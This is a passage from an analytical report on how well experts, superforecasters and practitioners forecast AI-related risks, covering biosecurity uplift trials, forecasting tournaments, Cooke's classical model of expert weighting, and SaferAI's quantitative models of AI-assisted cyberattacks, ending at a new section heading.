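The trial doesn't entirely support the idea that experts overrate beginners at everything. People who knew the work well misjudged which parts would stop a beginner. Hong and colleagues expected cell culture to be hard because people normally learn it from a teacher, but 69% of those with chatbots and 55% of those without managed it. The DNA and virus tasks were much harder than pilot tests and expert consultations had suggested. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 40.4% of people with chatbots and 18.8% of those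 without would complete all three tasks.

Experts may also have overrated what a beginner can get out of a chatbot. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues argue that a trained biologist might spot such mistakes and ask a better question, while a beginner may not know anything is wrong. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

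The superforecasters may not have needed much laboratory knowledge to do better. Hong and colleagues cite evidence from social science that forecasters tend to overestimate how much an intervention will achieve, and anyone who knew this could have lowered their forecast.

A security engineer who estimates what an amateur criminal could do with AI faces a similar problem. Language models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the trial is now better evidence about the forecasters than about the current danger.

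### Biologists on the pace of AI

An earlier survey tested whether biologists could predict AI's progress in their own field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. More than half of the experts had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory research.

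The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test about fixing failed experiments. The superforecasters' answers were similar. Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

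Virologists should have known better than anyone how hard the test was, but the forecast also required knowing how fast language models were improving. Neither biological expertise nor a good forecasting record was enough to produce an accurate forecast.

People in this survey underestimated AI, while the Active Site forecasts overestimated how much it would help beginners. Both errors are possible because a model can answer a virologist's questions well without making a beginner good at laboratory work.

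The two surveys' risk estimates are also hard to reconcile. Since o3 had met the condition, the experts' own figures implied a risk of 1.5%. Yet the forecasters whom the institute questioned about the Active Site trial later that year gave 0.3% for 2028, even though their definition of an outbreak was slightly broader. They may have been different people, may not have known about o3's result, or may have doubted that a high score on a written test would help anyone start an epidemic. Whatever the reason, a forecast of the risk if AI gains a certain ability may not predict what people will believe once AI has it.

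The experts' answers about safeguards may be more useful to a government than either risk figure. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, and at 0.4% if there were also protections against misuse of AI models and compulsory checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

### The tournament's first results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allows a comparison across many more subjects. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated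 members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules that require no expertise, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend will continue. These rules were hard to beat because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. On these questions, taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest difference in accuracy between groups.

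Both groups were badly wrong about AI. The table lists the probability that each gave to the progress that actually occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
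| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these were ordinary yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' Brier score would be 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. In 2024 machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts expected faster progress in both fields, so their advantage on AI might reflect optimism about technology as much as knowledge, although the same people may not have answered both sets of questions.

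The institute also checked whether people who were more accurate on short-term questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero. Even if underwriters predicted next year's AI-related losses very well, that alone would not be a reason to trust their estimate of extinction risk.

### Experts on COVID-19

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) compared predictions for the end of 2020 from 140 experts and 2,086 other people, who had answered the same questions in a British survey that April. It checked the predictions of deaths against the official count and the other predictions against estimates.

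| Prediction for the end of 2020 | Experts' median | Public's median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in Britain | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| Infections in Britain | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, Britain | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.6 |

The experts' median was closer than the public's on every question, but the experts were far too confident. Recchia and colleagues asked everyone for ranges that had a 75% chance of containing the right answer, so on average three of a person's four ranges should have contained it. The average was 1.8 for experts, 0.5 for the public, and 0.7 for members of the public who were good with numbers. Skill with numbers therefore doesn't fully explain the experts' advantage.

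Most of these experts did not treat patients. The group included 65 statisticians, 44 mathematical modellers, 35 clinicians and 19 epidemiologists, with some people counted in more than one category. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports a survey of health care workers. In March 2020 they predicted the pandemic better than other people did, but still underestimated it.

Specialists also struggled with forecasts only a week ahead. Recchia and colleagues describe a survey in which 18 American experts on infectious disease modelling predicted the number of reported cases on 22 March 2020. Their combined forecast gave an 80% chance that the number would be between 7,061 and 24,180, but the actual number was 33,404.

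Recchia and colleagues cite a group of experienced amateurs on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, that appears to have beaten infectious disease modellers on several COVID-19 questions. Similarly, experts and practised generalists in the tournament both did far better than the public.

### Prominence, status and accuracy

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how well political experts forecast world events and found that they were overconfident. According to Recchia and colleagues, Tetlock and his collaborators also asked the experts how often they advised policymakers, consulted for governments or businesses, and gave media interviews. Experts who were more in demand tended to be more overconfident. Tetlock suggests that confident people attract more attention and may also seek it out.

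Tetlock's finding raises a concern about surveys that recruit prominent people, as LEAP does. It is a reason not to assume that a famous researcher will forecast better than a little-known engineer, though it doesn't mean that the engineer would do better.

People whose employers check their forecasts may instead be underconfident. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 3,500 forecasts from intelligence reports, which found that events the analysts called likely happened more often than their wording implied. One possible reason is that analysts have to answer for their mistakes.

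*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether experts can recognise who among them is accurate. At six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, 123 people working in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology introduced themselves and rated how well they and the others would do. They then answered five to ten factual questions about their subject.

Workshop participants agreed closely about who the best experts were. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them was between 0.68 and 0.94. People with more years of experience got higher ratings. But the ratings had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in any workshop, before or after discussion.

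Status may still be weakly related to accuracy. In nine of the 12 comparisons, people with higher status were slightly more accurate, and the average correlation was about 0.2. Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, too few to detect a weak relationship. A correlation of 0.2 would explain about 4% of the differences in accuracy, far less than the participants expected. Discussion was more useful, since it improved average accuracy in all six workshops.

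*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* compared people more directly by where they worked. Seventy-six people answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. The 25 from government, the 33 from universities and the 18 from consultancies, charities and elsewhere were about equally accurate and well calibrated. There was some evidence that people who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than those who had not. If anything, that favours the researchers who already make up most of the respondents in AI surveys, though the study did not test questions whose answers practitioners would know from daily work.

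### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

If neither profession nor status identifies accurate people, organisers can test forecasters' accuracy directly. Roger Cooke, a risk analyst at the research institute Resources for the Future, and his colleagues developed the best-known method in the 1980s, which he calls the classical model. Analysts have used it for volcanoes, nuclear safety and food-borne disease, and in 2017 the US National Academies recommended it for work on the social cost of carbon.

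The test uses seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon find out but the experts don't know. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes whose seed questions included the weight of fish that commercial boats landed in 2006. Government agencies published the figures after the experts had answered. General knowledge questions don't work as seed questions because experts answer them no better than anyone else, and their answers don't predict how well they perform in their own field.

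For each question, an expert gives three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below. Over many questions, about 5% of the true values should therefore fall below the lowest number, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest.

The calibration score measures how far the expert's results are from this pattern. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the formula:

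gap = 2 × M × the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four intervals

Here M is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true values that fell in an interval, and p is the share that should have fallen there. Suppose that expert A answers ten questions and the true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 times in the four intervals. The gap is 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.89 + 0.4 ln 0.89 + 0.1 ln 2), or about 0.89. A perfectly calibrated expert would have a gap at least that large about 83% of the time, through luck alone, so A's calibration score is 0.83. Expert C, whose ranges miss six of the ten true values, has a gap of 15.0 and a score of about 0.002. (With only ten questions, the conversion from gap to score is approximate.)

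An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which measures how far the expert's answer is from one that spreads the probability evenly over all possible values. If A answers 40, 50 and 60 to a question about a percentage, A puts 45% of the probability on each of the intervals 40–50 and 50–60, which each cover 10% of the scale, and 5% on each of the intervals 0–40 and 60–100, which each cover 40%. The information score for that question is 2 × 0.45 ln(0.45/0.10) + 2 × 0.05 ln(0.05/0.40), or 1.15. The analyst averages the scores over all the questions.

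Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, except that anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off (0.05 in this example) gets no weight. The figures are rounded after the calculation.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical answer | 40, 50, 60 | 30, 50, 70 | 45, 50, 55 |
| True values in each interval | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.002 |
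| Information score | 1.15 | 0.55 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.003 |
| Weight | 81% | 19% | 0% |

C gave the most precise answers but was wrong too often. Suppose A, B and C then put the chance that an AI-assisted attack would cost more than $1 billion at 5%, 10% and 60%. The pooled estimate is 6% with these weights, compared with 25% with equal weights.

### How real panels scored

Most experts do badly on calibration tests. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reviewed 49 studies with 516 experts, on subjects that included air traffic control, gas pipes and sea-level rise. Only 133 of the experts (26%) had a calibration score above 0.05, but most panels had at least one or two of them.

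Combining experts' answers helps even when the individual experts score poorly. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of the experts in one collection of studies scored below 0.05, compared with 6.7% of the combined answers in a similar collection. Some of the combined answers used equal weights, and others used weights based on performance.

In the Great Lakes study, nine experts had calibration scores from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. The panel scored 0.044 with equal weights and 0.928 with performance weights, which relied on only two of the nine experts. This comparison overstates the benefit of performance weights, because the same questions were used to choose the experts and to test the result. Performance weights hardly changed the median estimates of the damage. They mainly narrowed the ranges, which were on average 34% wider with equal weights.

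For a fairer test, Cooke and colleagues used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights got a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. They gave narrower ranges but were slightly worse on calibration, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. Someone who cares more about calibration than narrow ranges might still prefer equal weights.

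Cooke and colleagues also checked whether the differences between experts were due to luck. They randomly shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of real people's answers. If the differences were all luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels, which would happen by luck in only two or three studies. Some experts are therefore consistently better than others at estimating across different questions.

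Organisers of AI surveys could use this method to find the accurate people in any profession, but citation counts are a poor substitute. Colson and Cooke report that weights derived from experts' citations can produce poorly calibrated panels. The hard part is finding seed questions that resemble the real one. Hanea and Nane warn that experts who do well at one kind of task may not do well at another, and that researchers know little about how well experts extend their knowledge to neighbouring subjects. Seed questions about last year's ransomware attacks would be easy to write but may be too unlike a question about catastrophe.

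### What practice teaches

Burgman and colleagues note that experience improves judgement in fields such as weather forecasting, where feedback is quick, personal and hard to misread. A forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day whether it rained. Operators get similar feedback on how long a system takes to restart, and hospital technicians on how often a backup fails, so their estimates of these quantities should be better than an outsider's. Security engineers also get quick feedback on parts of their work, but this doesn't guarantee that they are well calibrated about attacks that use AI.

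Practice also teaches people how one failure leads to another. An operator may know that two safety systems depend on the same power supply, which a superforecaster may not think to ask about. That knowledge can change a risk model even if the operator is bad at estimating the probability of the result. In the shuttle programme, engineers who inspected cracked parts gave far more realistic estimates than their managers.

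Nobody gets much practice with rare disasters. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, about three quarters of people will never see it in a thirty-year career. Those who do may overestimate how common it is. Before 2020, many doctors had decades of experience with infectious disease, but none had seen a new virus close most of the world's schools.

People also learn more from their work about what they and their colleagues can do than about what strangers can do. Colson and Cooke note that if an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour, there may be no experts who can predict it. This applies to much of the risk from AI, which depends on what criminals will attempt, how far beginners will get and whether the public will follow instructions in an emergency. A virologist can list the steps in making a virus and explain how each one fails, but Active Site had to let 153 people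 try them to find out how many beginners would succeed.

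## What would security engineers and system operators change?

LEAP's panellists most often expected a major AI disaster to come from cyberattacks, which security engineers deal with every day, or from infrastructure errors, which system operators deal with. Security specialists have estimated parts of the risk in smaller studies, and a few researchers have tested how good their judgement is. There is less evidence on operators, and most of it comes from a survey about how organisations protect themselves.

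### Nine models of a cyberattack

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

| Attacker | Attack | Typical victim |
|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist | Invoice fraud by email | Small firm or regional bank |
| One to three criminals | Data theft with bought passwords | Clinic, law firm or school |
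| One to three criminals | Password theft, for sale to other criminals | Small or medium-sized firm |
| A gang of about ten | Flooding a service with traffic | Bank, retailer or telecoms company |
| A gang of about ten | Ransomware | Firm with 75 to 250 employees |
| A gang of about ten | Ransomware | Firm with up to a few thousand employees |
| A leading state unit | Power cut | Mid-sized electricity company |
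| A leading state unit | Power cut | Electricity company serving several US states |
| A top state unit | Theft of weapons designs | Large defence contractor |

SaferAI left out attacks it considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and attacks in which it expected AI to make little difference. So it is not very surprising that AI raised the estimated risk in most of the nine attacks it kept.

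Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. SaferAI divided each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and reaching other machines on it, and counted the whole attack as a failure if any step failed. The chance of success is therefore the product of the chances for each step. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that groups attackers' actions under 14 aims.

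SaferAI used figures from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the press to set starting values for a world without useful AI, and one security expert checked each model. The public record is poor because criminals advertise their successes but not their failures, and many victims keep quiet to protect their reputations.

SaferAI then estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had AI of a given ability. It assumed that no safeguards would limit their use of the AI, and it did not model any improvement in defences. Both choices raise the estimates. Security engineers could estimate how defences would improve, since most of them work on improving defences.

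### How one factor changes the total

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each attempt 50 attacks a year. An attack has four steps, which succeed 20%, 50%, 50% and 80% of the time, so 4% of attempts succeed. If a successful attack costs the victim $1 million, the yearly loss is 100 × 50 × 0.04 × $1 million, or $200 million. The table shows how changing each factor affects the loss.

| Change | Groups | Success rate | Damage per success | Yearly loss |
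|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 4% | $1 million | $200 million |
| AI doubles success at the first step | 100 | 8% | $1 million | $400 million |
| AI makes the last step certain | 100 | 5% | $1 million | $250 million |
| AI attracts five times as many groups | 500 | 4% | $1 million | $1 billion |
| The same, but defenders cut first-step success to 5% | 500 | 1% | $1 million | $250 million |
| Victims recover faster | 100 | 4% | $400,000 | $80 million |

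An AI system that performs the last step perfectly increases the loss by only a quarter, because criminals already succeed at that step four times out of five. Tests of AI ability could therefore show a large improvement at a step like this that barely changes the loss. The number of attackers has no similar limit. It depends on how many people want to commit this crime and can afford to, which no test of an AI system measures.

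Murray and colleagues describe another approach, by Rodriguez and colleagues, that comes closer to measuring which attacks criminals have the resources to carry out. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real incidents in which attackers used AI, and asked experts which steps take up at least 10% of an attack's resources. They then measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. Someone who has run simulated attacks for clients knows from experience whether a step takes an afternoon or three weeks.

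### Where nine security experts agreed

SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed. It had looked for people with an established record in the field or experience of similar studies, so an expert could qualify without defending systems for a living. The nine worked on only one of the models, which covered ransomware against smaller firms. They gave estimates in two rounds under the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters led an online discussion between the rounds.

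The experts agreed most closely on the chance that each step of an attack would succeed. They differed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, and these differences grew as the imagined AI became more capable. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes that this could partly be arithmetic, since a probability cannot exceed 100% but the number of attackers has no such limit. Whatever the cause, the differences affect the total. In the invented example, two experts who agree on the 4% success rate but expect 120 and 600 criminal groups would give totals that differ by a factor of five.

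Another possible explanation is that penetration testers learn from their work whether an attack step succeeds, often on the same day, but not how many criminals will take up ransomware next year. Adding more of them to the panel might make the estimates for each step more reliable but do little to resolve the largest disagreements.

SaferAI also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as people might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. On a scale where 1 means they always did and 0 means no relationship, the nine experts scored from 0.08 to 0.80, with an average of 0.38. Some evidently widened their ranges little when they disagreed with the group. The scores don't show who was right, because all nine experts could have been wrong in the same direction.

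Some answers were also odd. One expert's estimate for a world with AI was a third of the starting value for a world without it, and SaferAI suspects that the expert ignored the starting value. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. Each expert supplied a ninth of the result, so one expert's mistake affects it far more than it would in a survey of thousands.

### Real experts and simulated ones

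For the other eight models, SaferAI had an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five security experts with different backgrounds. It tested these simulated experts on the ransomware model that the nine people had worked on. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and always within 15%. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were often lower, by up to 70%. The gaps compound when these estimates are multiplied together, and in some comparisons the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times the simulated one. A small share of very bad outcomes accounted for much of the human estimate.

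Practitioners may have given higher estimates than the simulated experts because they see a danger that a language model trained on public text misses, or because they let their imaginations run when a question had no upper limit. There are no outcomes to show which explanation is right, and SaferAI advises against using any of its exact figures for decisions, although it suspects that the simulated experts' estimates were too low. The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the people did. An organiser who used simulated underwriters or engineers to fill gaps in a panel might therefore get plausible averages for some questions but lose the disagreement that was the main reason for inviting a new profession.

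The simulated experts' figures implied that the AI of late 2025 would raise expected losses in seven of the nine models, most of all in invoice fraud by hobbyists. Expected losses fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. One reason the simulated experts gave was that AI tools would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. Part of the fall was an artefact, because their ranges were narrower than the starting model's and so excluded some of the worst outcomes.

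They also argued that existing criminals would not make many more attempts, because they lack the infrastructure and would risk attracting the police. A security engineer who has followed such criminals for years could say whether that is true. AI has improved a great deal since these estimates, so some of the obstacles may be gone.

### Are security experts well calibrated?

Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2014), in *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance*, looked for ways to recognise well-calibrated security experts without testing them. They ran four surveys on different areas of cybersecurity, with 271 participants in total. They compared each person's calibration with their length of experience, self-rated expertise and closeness to the other experts' answers.

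Only closeness to the other experts was a useful guide to calibration. Its average correlation was 0.407, which accounts for about 17% of the differences between people. Neither experience nor self-rated expertise correlated significantly with calibration. These results compare experts with one another, so they don't show whether the typical security expert is well calibrated. But they give an organiser no reason to prefer a security chief with twenty-five years in the job to an analyst with five. Burgman and colleagues had found similar results in their workshops with ecologists and health specialists.

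However, choosing people who agree with each other would be risky. They may agree about last year's attacks because they read the same published reports, and an engineer who disagrees about next year's attacks may have seen something new.

Organisers could test security experts with Cooke's method, which weights people by their answers to questions that the analyst can check. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) gives the example of asking how many new types of ransomware appeared over the last year. The answer is easy to score, but someone could know it from an industry newsletter and still not know how a particular company would cope with an attack.

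Security statistics also raise a problem described in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026). The usual score treats each test question as separate evidence, although a single unusual event can affect several answers. If the police broke up the largest ransomware gang in January, the year's figures for attacks, victims and ransom payments might all be lower than an expert expected, and the expert would lose marks three times for missing one event. A few large gangs or one badly flawed program can shape a whole year's figures, so test questions for security experts should cover several years and several kinds of attack.

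Security experts also disagree about how serious a given threat is. *A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security* cites earlier evidence that risk ratings depend on the rater, even among experts, and tests a more structured way of describing threats. The new descriptions did not reduce disagreement overall, but there were strong signs that they reduced it among the most expert raters. Non-experts seemed to do better with the old descriptions. A mixed panel may therefore need more than one version of the same question, which would make it harder to compare the professions' answers.

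### Estimated attacks and real attempts

In *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks*, Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012) also asked experts how often attackers succeed in using a software flaw to run their own code on somebody else's machine. They used Cooke's method to combine the answers. Across 16 scenarios, which differed in features such as the protection in place, the estimated success rate against servers ranged from 15% to 67%. In eight scenarios with attacks on client machines, which use a server's services, it ranged from 43% to 67%. A later experiment by two of the researchers provides a rough check on these estimates.

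Holm and Sommestad (2017), in *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, made 1,223 real attempts with ready-made attack programs, which they chose based on automated scans. Eight attempts succeeded, or about 0.7%, all with the same program. Even the lowest rate in the 2012 estimates would have meant about 183 successes. They concluded that attacks on servers were still too complicated for novices who could not adapt their tools to the target.

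The experiment shows how much effort it takes to turn a known flaw into a working attack. People who have not tried may assume that a published flaw is enough to break in. The result doesn't prove that the experts were wrong, because they had estimated success in defined scenarios, whereas the experiment used a standard tool that nobody had adjusted to fit the target machine.

The finding supports a lower estimate of today's risk from amateurs and possibly a higher estimate of what AI could add. If novices mainly lack the skill to adapt a tool, an AI system that supplies the skill could remove most of the obstacle. Raising the success rate from 0.7% to 15% would mean about 23 times as many successful attacks for the same number of attempts. The finding doesn't show that AI can do this for a beginner, and the laboratory trial, in which virologists overrated beginners, is a reason not to assume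 it. But a security engineer who knows that amateurs usually fail, and doesn't know why, could easily draw the wrong conclusion about AI.

### What worries security chiefs

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports a survey from August to October 2025. The 804 qualified respondents, from 92 countries, included 316 chief information security officers, who are in charge of an organisation's security, and 105 chief executives. Because the survey covered worries rather than probabilities, the answers can't go into a pooled estimate, but they show how the two jobs shape what people worry about.

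| Top concerns for their own organisation | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | Ransomware, then fraud | Fraud and phishing, then AI vulnerabilities |
| Security chiefs | Ransomware, then supply chain disruption | Ransomware, then supply chain disruption |

Chief executives' priorities changed within a year and now included AI, but security chiefs' top two priorities stayed the same. The World Economic Forum suggests that chief executives care most about preventing financial losses and preparing for new threats, while security chiefs want to keep operations running. If this difference carried over to surveys of AI risk, security chiefs might be slower than executives to raise their estimates after a wave of news about AI, which could reflect either steadiness or complacency.

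AI's absence from the security chiefs' top two doesn't mean they dismiss it. Of all respondents, 87% named AI vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025, and a risk can be the fastest-growing without yet being the largest. Someone who answers "ransomware" may well be thinking of AI-assisted ransomware, since ransomware gangs can use AI.

The answers also depended on how well an organisation could withstand an attack. Chief executives of highly resilient companies put AI vulnerabilities first, while those of companies with insufficient resilience put fraud and phishing first. People may only have time to worry about AI once they have dealt with more basic problems. A panel of security staff from well-funded companies could therefore seem more worried about AI than their colleagues at poorer organisations, who are still busy dealing with fraud.

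A security chief is usually a manager with a budget to defend, although the World Economic Forum places security chiefs on the front line, in contrast to the boardroom. An analyst on the night shift might disagree with the security chief, much as the shuttle engineers who inspected cracked parts gave very different figures from NASA's managers.

Respondents' main worries about generative AI also changed. The share most concerned about how it would help attackers fell from 47% in 2025 to 29% a year later, while the share most concerned about leaks of their own data rose from 22% to 34%. Employees who paste confidential files into a chatbot cause real losses, but such losses rarely come up in debates about catastrophe. The survey closed the month before Anthropic disclosed an espionage operation that had used AI at every stage of an attack, so the answers may already be out of date.

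### A forecast that depends on the decade

*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, a short expert report published by the US National Academies in June 2026, concludes that AI will probably favour attackers in the near term, because it reduces the time, skill and effort an attack takes. It says the advantage could later pass to defenders if AI lets them find and repair flaws continuously instead of in occasional rounds of checks. A news release by Galvin (2026), *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, summarises these conclusions.

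The authors quoted in the release include two university researchers and Paul England, a former Microsoft engineer. England called the short-term outlook concerning and the longer-term one "cautiously optimistic". The authors' optimism depends on somebody paying for better defences, and Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University warned that companies will keep putting new features first unless they have a reason to care about security. Restricting access to the most advanced models may help for a while, but the authors do not expect the protection to last.

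Security experts who accept this account might give a higher figure than everyone else for 2028 and a lower one for 2045. If their answers were averaged over both dates, they would appear to agree with the panel. A survey that includes them should therefore ask about several dates, and about the risk with and without heavy investment in defence. The report also warns that AI's abilities in this field are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure them, which makes any forecast a year or two old suspect, including the nine experts' figures.

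### What operators know about recovery

Security engineers know how attackers get in, but the damage depends largely on what happens after the break-in. In SaferAI's model of an attack on a mid-sized electricity company, tens of thousands of customers lose power for several hours to several days. If a break-in cuts power to 50,000 customers for six hours, they lose 300,000 customer-hours of supply. If the same break-in cuts it for three days, they lose 3.6 million, twelve times as much.

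The people who run a power network have a better idea of how long an outage caused by a cyberattack would last. If thirty substations each need a two-hour visit from a repair crew, including travel, before the power can come back, ten crews would finish in six hours, but three would need twenty. Studying the attacker's software won't reveal how many crews are on duty at a weekend, or how many of their members have ever operated the equipment by hand.

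Operators can also judge whether an alarming event was dangerous. In April 2025, according to the World Economic Forum, hackers opened a floodgate at a Norwegian hydropower dam and released 500 litres of water a second for four hours, a total of 7,200 cubic metres, or nearly three Olympic swimming pools. That much water could be disastrous or hardly noticeable depending on the river below the dam, which the operator knows and a modeller may not. The operator might worry more about the four hours, since an intruder who can hold a gate open that long could try something worse.

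Manual controls, spare capacity and practised staff reduce the damage, and a modeller who has never worked in a plant may leave them out. A hospital that loses its records system can go back to paper for a while, and a water company may have a day's supply in its tanks. These are reasons to expect operators to give lower estimates than outsiders.

### What operators know about weak points

The same people know which protections exist in policy but not in practice. Companies used to keep the computers that run industrial equipment separate from their office networks, but the World Economic Forum reports that this separation has almost disappeared. Factories and power companies also replace equipment slowly, because it is expensive and the business depends on it. Of all survey respondents, 31% named outdated systems as one of their greatest obstacles to withstanding attacks.

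Oversight is weak as well. Among organisations with industrial systems, 16% report security problems in those systems to their boards, 20% have a dedicated security team for them, and 32% monitor them with specialised tools. The security chief is directly responsible for them in only 36% of these organisations. A panel that recruited only security chiefs would therefore miss many of the people who know the most about attacks on power stations and factories.

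Shared dependencies are easy to overlook from outside. Suppose a plant has two backup systems, each of which fails 5% of the time for reasons of its own. A modeller who treats them as independent will calculate a 0.25% chance that both fail. But if both rely on the same supplier's software, and a fault in it stops both 1% of the time, the chance is about 1.2%, nearly five times as high. Most organisations have not looked for such links among their suppliers and partners. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 44% of highly resilient organisations and 23% of those with insufficient resilience had mapped their partners and assessed their exposure to risk.

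Skipped maintenance and informal habits that have replaced the official procedure are even less visible. A backup generator may not have run under full load for years, and staff may share one password because the proper login takes too long in an emergency. But workarounds can also give staff practice. Nurses whose records system crashes every month know how to manage without it, while those with a very reliable system may never have tried. Operators could say whether such habits help or hurt only if asked about a particular site, and they might answer frankly only if their employer could not see the reply.

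AI could change this balance before anyone launches an attack. If it takes over routine control of a plant, staff will get less practice at running the plant by hand, and the manual fallback that justified a low estimate may slowly disappear. If many plants buy the same AI system, one error could affect all of them at once. Most of operators' experience in managing failures comes from equipment that did not share an AI system with other equipment.

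The results would depend heavily on which operators take part. Among organisations with insufficient resilience, 85% lack the staff they need for their security goals, compared with 22% of highly resilient ones. The understaffed organisations have the most alarming things to report but the least time to fill in a questionnaire. Confidence also varies by region, with 84% of respondents in the Middle East and North Africa confident that their country could protect its critical infrastructure, compared with 13% in Latin America and the Caribbean. A panel of operators from one region could therefore give a very different answer from a panel of people with the same jobs in another.

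### Would their estimates be higher or lower?

Security engineers would probably raise the estimates. Their job involves looking for ways to break into systems, and they know about successful attacks that were never reported in the news. People who find the threat exciting or frightening may also be more likely to choose the job. The nine experts on SaferAI's panel expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, although the 34 people who declined or did not answer might have expected a smaller one.

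Security engineers and system operators also have experience that would probably lower their risk estimates. Security engineers see attacks fail because a tool doesn't fit the target, and operators see systems recover from faults that looked fatal on paper. This should matter most for extreme outcomes, which require an attack to succeed and every form of recovery to fail. Suppose an outsider gives a 10% chance that an AI-assisted attack will cut off a large region's electricity, and a 5% chance that such a power cut would last more than a month. Together, these give a 0.5% chance of a power cut that long. An operator might put the attack at 20% but think that only one such power cut in 200 would last more than a month, which gives 0.1%, a fifth of the outsider's figure.

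That confidence could be misplaced, because operators learn about recovery from failures that leave the rest of the world working, and an extreme AI disaster might not. When a storm brings down power lines, crews and spare parts arrive from places the storm missed. An attack on many countries at once would leave nobody to send them. Security engineers' experience is limited in a similar way, because they mostly face human attackers who want money and prefer to leave their victims able to pay.

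A low answer might also reflect uncertainty more than knowledge. In *A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security*, less confident raters tended to rate threats as less severe. An operator who has never thought about human extinction might give a low estimate for the same reason, and the organisers could mistake it for a judgement based on knowledge of how systems recover.

The effect on forecasts would therefore most likely depend on the size of the harm. Security engineers would probably raise the estimates for frequent, costly attacks over the next few years. Operators would probably lower the estimates for disasters that have to last for months, but raise them for failures that spread through shared suppliers. Neither profession has much experience relevant to extinction beyond the early steps toward it, so a survey limited to extinction would miss most of what they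 know.

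## What would actuaries and insurers change?

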